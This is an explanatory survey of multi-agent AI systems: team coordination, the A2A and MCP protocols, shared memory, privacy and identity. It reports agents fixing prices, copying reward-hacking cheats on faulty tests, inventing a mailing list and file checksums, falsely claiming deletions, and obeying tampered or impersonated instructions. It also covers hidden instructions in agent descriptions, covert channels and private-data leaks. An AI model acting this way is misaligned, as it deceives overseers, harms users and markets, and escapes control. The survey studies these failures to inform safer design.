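In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin phones to postpone next week's blood test. An hour later his daughter phones about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just given her father an antibiotic. According to his chart, he needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin. The coordinator takes both calls, but in a team, different agents take them. When facts were split across calls like this, teams trailed coordinators by 8 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the teams for three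 of the five models came within about 4 points of their coordinators.

Letting agents send messages did not always help. In the episodes run both with and without messaging, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time when silent and 69.5% when they could send messages. Qwen3.8-max teams also did better when silent, but GPT-5.6-terra teams did slightly worse. Silent agents could still read the shared calendar and the notes on each patient's record.

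Paliskara and colleagues don't establish why messages hurt Opus 5, but it usually didn't lack information. For 80% of the patients it missed when the facts were spread out, one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Three added instructions fixed most of this: to offer urgent patients at least a same-day visit, to act on news from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With them, Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% and Sonnet 5 teams from 65.3% to 91.8%. Both then beat their coordinators, which had not received the instructions.

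### Ordering before reading the messages

In the last environment, agents place a group order for people who each have their own assistant. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has written that he would rather have two cheap gluten-free side dishes than use up the team's money on a special meal. The order succeeds if it respects that request.

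The request often reached the agent placing the order too late. In 94% to 99% of completed team orders, that agent either already had the request or had a message about it on the way. But the request was in its context at checkout in only 47% to 67% of orders. When it was, the order respected the request in 56% to 68% of cases, compared with 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes to test possible fixes. Because results vary by chance, 45.5% of the failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded when rerun without changes. A guard that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages raised this to 73.1%. For Sonnet 5, the guard raised the success rate from 30.3% to 62.3%. Like optimistic concurrency control, the guard blocks actions that may rest on outdated information, but an agent can still ignore a request after reading it.

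Allowing only a lead to check out group orders made almost no difference, at 47.4% for Opus 5 and 29.4% for Sonnet 5. In the budget environment, the lead decided which jobs to fund, which nobody had been doing, but the lead in the group orders only controlled the checkout and could still use it before reading the messages. Naming a lead helps little if the problem is that information arrives too late.

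House rules in the prompt helped, but less reliably than a guard would. The rules barred agents from checking out until everyone had something in the order, and from changing another person's items without asking that person's agent. In new episodes with the rules, Opus 5 teams respected the request in 58% of cases, up from 44%, and Sonnet 5 teams in 61%, up from 37%. But more than 90% of the edits to other people's items that violated the request still came before any message from the other person's agent.

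A coordinator avoids many of these problems, but people have to agree to share one agent and tell it what they want. Employees of one company might do so, but two firms negotiating with each other probably would not. Paliskara and colleagues note that shared workspaces may also lack a lead.

### Sharing less

Agents can also avoid collisions by staying out of each other's files. In Anthropic's computer-game experiment, most of the newer models got their changes merged this way. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and merged few of them. Only Sonnet 5 both worked extensively on shared files and merged most of its changes.

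Having agents work in separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflicts, and may be all a project needs. But a high merge rate doesn't show that the pieces fit together. Every group produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a pace too fast for people to play.

Whether the task can be divided also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and task, giving teams and single agents the same total computing budget. On financial research, teams with a central coordinating agent scored 80.8% higher than single agents. Separate agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time, and the coordinating agent combined their findings.

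In a game where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any agent could check both instantly. Only a third agent did the necessary work. Messages between the agents used up computation they needed for reasoning. On a test of repairing real software, teams scored 2% to 15% lower than single agents.

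Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems. This threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explained less than half of the variation in results, and the newest models they tested date from 2025. A team may also be worth using when speed matters more than the computing budget.

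## Channels and protocols for messages between agents

Agents that share work often need to exchange messages, although the clinic teams sometimes did better without them. Whether messages help depends on which agents can message each other, the form of the messages, and what the agents choose to say.

### Channel, protocol and norm

A channel is any route by which one agent can reach another, even if engineers didn't build it for messages. Reid and colleagues count a shared file system as a channel, because an agent that reads a file can react to what another agent wrote there. A protocol fixes the format of messages and the order in which agents may send them. A norm is an expectation about what agents should say, for example that they should admit when they are guessing.

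In Ruth and Daniel's repository, a notice board that both agents can read would be a channel, and a rule that every notice has the same fields would be a protocol. A norm would be the expectation that Daniel's agent posts its notice before it starts and honestly estimates when it will finish. Software can't easily enforce honesty, because a false estimate has the same format as a true one.

### One task under Agent2Agent

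Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent give work to another. Google published it in April 2025. More than 150 organisations now support it, and the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, maintains it. Its ancestor is the Contract Net, a protocol Smith published in 1980 for sharing out tasks among programs.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes a planning agent that asks another company's agent for a driving route without tolls. The table traces a task like this one and includes a question about the arrival time to show what happens when the route agent lacks information.

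| Step | What the agents do | State of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planning agent downloads the route agent's card | No task yet |
| 2 | The planning agent sends a message with the start, the destination and the wish to avoid tolls | Submitted |
| 3 | The route agent starts work | Working |
| 4 | The route agent asks when the traveller has to arrive | Input required |
| 5 | The planning agent answers and includes the task's number | Working |
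| 6 | The route agent sends the finished route | Working |
| 7 | The route agent declares the task finished | Completed |

The agent card is a file at a fixed address on the company's website. It gives the agent's name and skills, how to log in, and a list of addresses for reaching the agent, in order of preference. The planning agent uses the first address whose technical format it supports. The finished route is called an artifact. An artifact can also be a document or a table of data.

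A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected. Once it has ended, the planning agent can't reopen it, and sending it another message produces an error. While the task is running, the planning agent can check its state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the route agent an address to send them to. The last option suits long tasks, because the planning agent's connection may fail before the work is done.

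The planning agent never sees the route agent's model, tools, memory or plan, so it can judge the route agent only by its messages and results. The A2A project presents this restriction as a way to protect each company's intellectual property.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to a tool or data source. A request might name a search tool and the search term "otters", and the tool's server returns the results. In the version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request contains everything the server needs to process it, so the server doesn't have to keep a record of earlier requests. If the server needs the user to confirm something, it returns a question, and the agent's software repeats the request with the answer attached. The tool's name also appears in a header, outside the main text of the request, so a company can block or count calls to a tool without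 reading the rest of the request.

The two protocols often work together. The route agent could use MCP to look up traffic on a map service while working for the planning agent through A2A.

### What a correct message leaves open

These protocols give software from different companies a shared way to identify what kind of message it has received and whether a task is still running. They can also help establish where a message came from. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that an agent card can carry a digital signature, which lets another agent confirm that the card came from the domain it names. Without this check, an attacker could copy a trusted company's card and change only the address where agents send their work.

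A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer is honest, because a fraudster can correctly sign a card for their own domain. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare advises developers to verify the signature first and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind it.

A2A also doesn't define what a skill is. If the planning agent looks for a specialist in routes, it has to rely on a description written by the specialist's owner. That description might overstate what the specialist can do, or contain hidden instructions for any model that reads it. A status of "completed" means only that the route agent has declared the task finished. The route may still include a toll road, and the planning agent can detect this only by checking the route.

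A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation, but leaves its users to decide who is entitled to give it. AGNTCY gives the example of an agent that stops before restarting a payment service. If the agent that receives the request is working for another agent, it can pause too and pass the request on. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) adds that MCP and A2A can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for what it did.

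### A form that exposes missing facts

Honest agents can also misunderstand each other even when their messages are valid. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot to book a trip to Sydney for a conference the following week, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot can look up the dates and the venue, but another agent makes the booking.

Suppose the chatbot passes on the request as a sentence that is accurate but omits where the contractor lives and which class to book. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive based at head office, since this is usually true and nothing in the message contradicts it. The agent then books a business-class flight from the wrong airport.

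Now suppose the chatbot has to fill in a form with separate fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. It leaves two fields empty, so the booking agent stops and asks the chatbot to get the answers from the contractor. The booking agent doesn't need better judgement than before, because it can see which fields are empty.

Reid and colleagues call this a structured handoff and consider it one of the most effective technical measures for agents within one organisation. The travel example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it experimentally. A form works only if its designer thought of the right fields and the first agent leaves a field empty when it doesn't know the answer. If the chatbot had guessed that the contractor lived near head office and entered the airport there, the form would have been complete but the flight still wrong. Agents therefore also need a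 norm against guessing. An A2A message can carry such a form, but the protocol doesn't require one.

### A forum for finding software flaws

A channel that delivers messages intact may not improve the agents' work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

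With the model Mythos Preview, the agents on the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten flaws per million tokens. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million.

Much of this advantage came from where the agents looked. Anthropic had told the separate agents to concentrate on the core directories of each program, while the forum agents could search anywhere. About half of the flaws the forum agents found were outside those directories. Within the core directories, the two methods found flaws at roughly similar cost, so the experiment doesn't show that messages make agents better at searching the same code.

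The forum may have helped the agents decide where to search. They built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so a company that wants to find as many as possible has a reason to use both.

Searching for flaws is an unusually forgiving task, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil another agent's work. Agents that can exchange messages don't always cooperate. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

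### Price-fixing with and without messages

In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents competed as sellers. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so the sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

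Anthropic then removed all direct channels. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using the public list of offers. Equal prices don't prove collusion, since fierce competition can lead every seller to the same price. Anthropic nevertheless regards the matching as collusion, and the German petrol stations showed that pricing software can raise margins without any messages.

The list of offers was also a channel, in Reid and colleagues' broad sense, because each seller could announce a price to its rivals by offering it to customers.

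### Whom to believe

Agents also have to decide which messages to believe. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scouts sent it reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but because the reports overlapped, it could in principle identify the liar from the contradictions.

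Newer models were better at this. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The liar was a script that followed a simple pattern, so a liar that adapted to the listener might be harder to detect. The listener could detect the lies only because the scouts covered overlapping parts of the world.

A second experiment tested the opposite problem. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that showed the other option was better. For the group to choose correctly, an agent had to recognise that its fact mattered and tell the others, and they had to change their minds in response.

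Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the models could solve the problem. The groups had an open channel, but agents either kept the important facts to themselves or failed to persuade the group with them. Anthropic notes that human groups make the same mistake, since discussion tends to settle on what everyone already knows.

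Telling agents to be more sceptical might help the listener but make the group even less willing to believe the one agent with the decisive fact. Telling them to be more trusting would do the reverse. Anthropic argues that agents need institutions that make trust depend on circumstances. A court, for example, discounts testimony from a witness with something to gain but still hears a lone witness. But Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so a better model can improve on both problems at once without a new institution.

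### Copying an accepted cheat

Agents can also influence one another through the results they leave for others to see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Each agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong. For example, it might expect 12 when the correct answer was 13. Correct code would fail this test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, such as by adding a special case that returned 12 for that input. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task within the rules.

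In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Since one of these tests was wrong, the software accepted successful cheats and rejected correct code. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-luna, the model used in most experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

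| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| A cheat without a label | 64% |
| A cheat without a label, and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

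The warning named the faulty test and repeated the rule. It worked well when the cheat had no label, but most agents ignored it once the system had accepted the cheat. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. The AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat went on to cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take acceptance as permission, and the record may show them a method that works. There is evidence for both. Among agents that worked alone and had seen no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when told only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that information, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. But many agents copied cheats that had no label or that the system had rejected, so permission can't be the whole explanation.

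The effect also depended on the model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But it may not be safe in every setting. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

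To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One agent in each network cheated from the start, and another 64 always submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

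Cheating didn't always carry over to later problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents also cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference almost disappeared. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. This seems sensible, since the label caused much of the harm. In most of the experiments, though, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task contained a faulty test that rewarded cheating. The results show how readily agents copy a cheat under these conditions, but not how often the conditions arise in ordinary work.

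### Open channels without collusion

Like the port's message channel, a forum that helps agents find software flaws could also help sellers fix prices. Anderson expects this tension to grow as companies train agents to work in larger groups. Designers can reduce the risk by recording messages, restricting which agents can message each other, or having agents answer separately before they talk.

Recording messages keeps the benefits of an open channel. In the pricing game, a log of the private channel would have contained the agreement on minimum prices in plain words. Logs also help explain honest mistakes. Reid and colleagues recommend recording both each message and what each agent inferred from it. In the travel example, that record would show that the booking agent had assumed the traveller was an executive.

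Logs are less useful when people can't combine or understand them. A2A gives each task an ID, but Ghumare points out that one request may pass through several agents and tools that keep separate records. Anderson warns that agents trained under tight token limits may develop shorter messages that people find harder to read. Logs also can't show an agreement that the agents never put into words.

Cutting the links between agents can prevent explicit deals, but it has drawbacks. The groups with hidden facts could reach the right answer only if their members talked. In the pricing game, closing the private channel didn't stop the agents from matching prices, and it removed written evidence that an investigator could have used. It is unclear which pattern of links is safest. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were also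 linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to show whether the pattern mattered.

Agents may also find a channel that nobody intended. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages through a shared store. To keep agents apart, designers have to consider every place that one agent can write to and another can read.

Reid and colleagues suggest a less drastic measure for groups that vote or give opinions. Each agent gives its first answer without seeing the others', and the agents then contribute in varying order. This keeps the group from following whoever spoke first but still allows discussion afterwards. The hidden-fact groups might have done better if each agent had first listed everything it knew, though Anthropic did not test this. Coding agents could submit a first attempt before they open their teammates' record.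 Vaid's agents rarely cheated when the record was empty and nobody had told them how acceptance worked, so this would probably make first attempts more honest. Agents could still copy a cheat when they revised their work.

Having agents answer separately first is less useful when they tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend using different models and prompts within a group.

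These measures don't work well against sellers that match prices through public offers. The sellers already choose their prices separately, and the marketplace can't hide the offers from them without making it harder for buyers to compare prices. If prices stay public, the marketplace has to look for signs of collusion in them, such as prices that stay far above cost, and be able to penalise the sellers responsible.

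## Persistent and shared memory

Memory is information that an agent stores for later. The agent that writes it often doesn't know which agents will read it or why, and may no longer exist when they do. When an agent sends a message instead, it usually knows which agent will receive it, and the recipient can ask what it meant.

In 2025, the organisers of the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies pursue shared goals for weeks, replaced GPT-4.1, an agent that had written a story for the group. The remaining agents then couldn't find a complete draft, only fragments in several documents, according to AI Digest's timeline *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. A language model summarised the timeline, and it may contain errors.

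### Kinds of memory

The context window is the text a model can process at once. Anything else an agent needs to remember has to be stored outside the model.

| Kind | Who reads it | How long it lasts | Example in Ruth and Daniel's repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | One agent, while it works | Until the session ends or software shortens the text | The error message from the failing test |
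| Private notes | Later sessions of the same agent | Until someone edits or deletes them | "Ruth wants short commit messages" |
| Shared store | Any agent with access | Until someone edits or deletes it | A notes file about the logging change |
| Audit log | Mostly people who investigate a problem | For a set period, and agents can't alter it | A record of which agent restored the old calls |

Deleting something from one of these places doesn't remove it from the others. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. One researcher pressed an agent called Ash to delete his name from its memory. Ash removed the name from its files and told him the record was gone. But the whole conversation was still in its context window, and another researcher soon caught Ash admitting it knew him.

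Notes also lose detail as agents shorten them. In the AI Village, an agent updates its notes after every 40 actions and summarises them when they get too long. Kozobarich observes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the conclusions survive but the doubts and reasons often disappear. For example, the agents once offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and received a polite and probably automated rejection. They recorded this as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the project, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's staff were using it to check more than 100 million people.

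### What memory makes possible

Memory lets one agent continue another's work. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace that keeps a task's settings, the agent-generated code and its earlier versions, but no conversations or reasoning. A colleague can load the workspace and edit a draft without changing the published version. Leaving out the conversations probably keeps many stray guesses out of the handover, but it can also omit the reason for a decision. Ruth's agent would have needed that reason to tell that the logging change was deliberate.

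Records help only if later agents read them. Kozobarich reports that Village agents wrote guides for newcomers without telling the newcomers about them, and kept rediscovering lessons they had already written down. In TerraLingua, a simulated world that Kozobarich also describes, written records made knowledge more stable when agents read and revised them, but did little when agents didn't use them.

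Agents can also remember whom to distrust. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later compared their work, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira promised to refuse such requests. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the promise in Mira's files, so Mira might well have complied again in a later session.

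### The list of 93 contacts

In 2025, four AI Village agents (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4) were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate the story. Each had its own computer, email account and notes, and they shared a group chat and file store. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes what happened when they needed guests.

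o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file, and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. As Reid and colleagues describe, every agent that came across the file then treated it as proof that the list was real.

All four agents spent four days searching for the list's contents, although several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. According to AI Digest, o3 reported checksums, which are codes calculated from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. Each agent searched for more than eight hours, about all the time it had at two hours a day. AI Village reports that the agents eventually accepted that the list had never existed,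 while Reid and colleagues write that a person had to end the search.

Real information sometimes spread less well. Gemini emailed the other agents a picture it had made for the story, and they ignored it. The organisers don't know why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some doesn't. The agents developed another false memory about ten days later, when they became convinced that they had lost replies to their sign-up form. An organiser told them that one agent had probably made this up and "then you all recorded it to your memory".

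### Testing remedies on the list

A provenance tag records who created a piece of information and on what evidence. Reid and colleagues point out that a tag would have shown that Sonnet had created the empty file, not found it. This is probably the most useful remedy, since the file was convincing only because nobody could see where it came from. But a tag doesn't make a claim true. Opus's rebuilt list, for instance, had a real source in its mailbox, but it wasn't the list that o3 had described. *MAP-Graph* (2026) presents a shared memory that uses provenance records to decide what agents can retrieve and act on, and explicitly does not offer "automatic truth maintenance".

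A system could also require evidence before a private note enters the shared store. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that designers need rules for which memories agents should share, as well as for who may read them. An evidence requirement would have kept the list out of the shared store until an agent had opened a file with 93 names in it, though the agents could still have spread the claim through their group chat.

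Expiry dates suit information that was once true, such as a notice that Daniel's agent is editing a file, but the list was never true. A note set to expire after a week would have outlasted the search, and the agents could have renewed a one-day note each morning by recording that they were still looking. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes a more flexible design, in which agents favour memories that fit the team's current consensus over ones that are relevant but outdated. That design would have made things worse here because the consensus was wrong.

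Reid and colleagues also recommend checking stored facts regularly against an outside source. The people who corrected the agents were an excellent source, but the agents trusted their own records more. Kozobarich describes a Village incident, perhaps a different one, in which agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. They took the correction as gaslighting, even though their logs were evidence only that they had searched.

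Agents can also check in the wrong place. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 reported answering a reader's comment. A Claude Sonnet agent looked for the comment on its own blog, found nothing, and announced that the report was false, but the comment was on Opus's blog. A check needs to specify where to look and what result would settle the question. For the mailing list, an agent could have opened the file and counted the names, although it might then have concluded that the data had been lost.

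Rollback is easy only when someone notices the error early. Rolling back the shared files would have removed the empty file, but by then the claim was also in the chat and probably in the agents' notes. The organisers would have had to restore all three together and lose any good work done since.

The error spread to all four agents even though they came from three different companies. AI Village reports that o3 made up far more claims than the other agents, and that the others tended to take its claims at face value and store them. A mix of models protects a group only if at least one of them checks what the others write. The organisers banned o3 after months of such inventions. A ban stops an agent from adding false claims, but it doesn't remove the ones other agents have already copied.

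This is a single case with models from 2025. Newer models were much better at spotting a lying scout in Anthropic's experiment, so the same invention might not spread as far today.

### Private and shared tiers

Memory systems also have to hide some information from some readers. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that existing systems either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent a separate store, which stops agents from learning from one another. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design between these extremes.

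The system has a private tier, where only the user who contributed a piece of information can retrieve it, and a shared tier. Each piece has an unchangeable record of when it was created, which user and agents contributed to it, and which resources they used. The system also keeps one list of the agents each user may use and another of the resources each agent may access. These permissions can change at any time.

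When agent *a* serves user *u* at time *t*, it can read a shared piece *m* only if

*A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*, *t*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*, *t*).

Here *A*(*m*) is the set of agents that contributed to the piece, *R*(*m*) is the set of resources they used, *A*(*u*, *t*) is the set of agents the user may use, and *R*(*a*, *t*) is the set of resources the agent may access. The user needs permission for every contributing agent, and the agent needs access to all of those resources.

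Suppose a market agent and a finance agent answer Priya's question together, using a sales database and a budget file, and the system shares the result. Her colleague Tom then asks the finance agent something similar.

| Day | Tom may use | The finance agent may access | Can it use the stored result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The finance agent | The database and the budget | No, because the market agent contributed |
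| Tuesday | Both agents | The database and the budget | Yes |
| Wednesday | Both agents | The budget | No, because the result relies on the database |

The system checks current permissions each time an agent reads, so nobody has to find and delete the result on Wednesday. But it can't take back what Tom learned on Tuesday. If an agent writes a new note based on the result, the rule protects the information only if the note inherits the result's sources.

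Rezazadeh and colleagues ran three tests with GPT-4o. In one, five users with full access asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of the questions overlapped, shared memory cut calls to the agents' knowledge bases by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Accuracy stayed above 90% on average, slightly higher than without sharing. In a business simulation where only a strategy director could consult all the agents, limited sharing also reduced calls, but accuracy could not be scored because the questions had no correct answers.

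The last test added permissions step by step and then withdrew them. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use. These results don't show whether an answer ever revealed something it shouldn't have. Language models decide what to redact before the system stores a memory, and Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that these models may sometimes break the rules.

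Agents made fewer calls because they reused stored answers instead of consulting the original source, but this also gave them fewer chances to notice errors in those answers.

### One person's data in another person's answer

When one agent serves several people, it may reveal one person's information to another. Reid and colleagues say this is partly because developers mostly train models to talk to one user at a time. They cite results from 2023 and 2024 by Mireshghallah and colleagues, who found that models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tests that involved summarising meetings, even when prompted to protect it. They also cite a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, in which models became much worse at withholding information as conversations grew longer, so short tests probably understate the problem.

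*GateMem* (2026) tested newer models on memories shared by an average of about 13 people, in medical, office, education and household settings. A patient's relative, for example, might be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the lab results. The table shows GPT-5.4's results in two of the settings, as percentages. A violation means the agent leaked protected information, or failed to refuse or redact when it should have.

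| How the agent used memory | Medical: useful answers | Medical: violations | Office: useful answers | Office: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 91 | 10 | 90 | 34 |
| Search of past entries | 65 | 25 | 74 | 30 |
| Search with access rules | 37 | 11 | 76 | 20 |
| Mem0, a separate memory system | 38 | 28 | 40 | 16 |

No method was both useful and safe. Adding access rules to the search reduced violations in both settings, but in the medical one it also cut useful answers by almost half. Agents sometimes leaked information while appearing to withhold it. For example, when a relative asked whether a chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection, an agent marked its answer as redacted but confirmed that it was for the infection.

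Agents also had trouble forgetting facts that someone had asked to have deleted. GPT-5.4, given the whole history, failed 2% to 11% of the tests, depending on the setting, for example by confirming such a fact. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed 26% to 65%.

Software can prevent the simplest leaks without relying on the model's judgement. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with invented users in which a shared search returned other people's entries. Giving each user a separate store, filtering by owner, or checking ownership before the model saw the results each stopped this. *AIM* (2026) blocks other users' private memories in the search index itself. Such filters work well when each memory belongs to one person, but they are less useful when someone, such as a patient's relative, may see only part of an entry.

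An agent may also judge the same information differently depending on how someone asks for it. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused to give an outsider its owner's social security number, which was in an email. When the outsider asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number, bank details and medical information.

### Who can write to an agent's memory

The agents in that study could edit their own notes and even their operating instructions. Shapira and colleagues gave them email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted access to their own machines. This setup went against the advice of the agent software's makers, who don't intend the software for several users. The study therefore documents what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often.

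One researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the chat server with him. Ash saved a link to it in its memory file, but the document was on a website where the researcher could still edit it. He added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in certain ways, such as trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time at first, but always complied after the researcher reworded the instructions. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and sent the link to another agent without being asked.

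To prevent this, the agent would have needed a fixed copy of the document, or a check that the text had not changed since its owner approved it. A provenance tag on the link would not have been enough, because the document was harmless when Ash saved it. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had a similar weakness. Reid and colleagues report that people could edit existing posts there without logging in, so a post that someone had checked could later become an attack.

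Memory can also carry a harmful goal from one agent to the next. The survey of memory security describes agents that researchers prompted with such goals. The agents could store the goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents used shared files instead.

Missing memories can be dangerous too. Another researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in their original channel because the researcher's user ID had not changed. But in a new private channel, Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted him as its owner. On his instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, settings and records of past conversations. A shared list of verified user IDs could have prevented the deception, and an audit log that Ash could not edit would have preserved a record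 of what happened.

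## Identity and reputation

The agent Ash caught a man impersonating its owner in one channel, but accepted him as its owner in a new channel because it could not tell that he was the same person. Agents that deal with each other have the same problem. An agent must confirm that it is dealing with the same agent as before if it is to use what it knows about that agent's past conduct.

### Which agent acted, and who answers for it

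An agent's identity shows which agent took an action. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* for identifying each instance, a running copy of a model with its own user, tools, memory and history. Two instances of one model can behave differently, so the model's name is not enough to identify an agent. Binding links an instance to the person or company accountable for it. Reputation is a record of past conduct that others use to decide how to treat an agent.

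An agent needs its own identity before it can have a reputation. Suppose Ruth's and Daniel's agents both save their changes under the account "coding-bot", and one of them keeps breaking the tests. The repository shows that coding-bot broke them nine times, but nobody can tell which agent to watch. Separate accounts would show that it was Ruth's. But if Ruth then starts a replacement under a new name, its record will be clean unless the system has linked both names to her.

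An agent can be bound to its principal without making the principal's name public. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's number plate, which a registry can trace to a person. Existing tools only partly support this. For example, a login token identifies an agent to one service but cannot link its actions across services or connect subagents to the agent that started them.

### When a record makes cooperation pay

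Suppose two firms' agents exchange data. Each earns 3 if both send good data and 1 if both send junk. If only one sends junk, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. A single exchange is a prisoner's dilemma, in which sending junk earns an agent more whatever the other agent does.

Now suppose that after each exchange there is a chance δ of another one. Both agents start honestly, but if either sends junk, the other sends junk for ever after. An honest agent expects to earn 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats today earns 5 now and 1 in every later exchange. Honesty pays at least as well if

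3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

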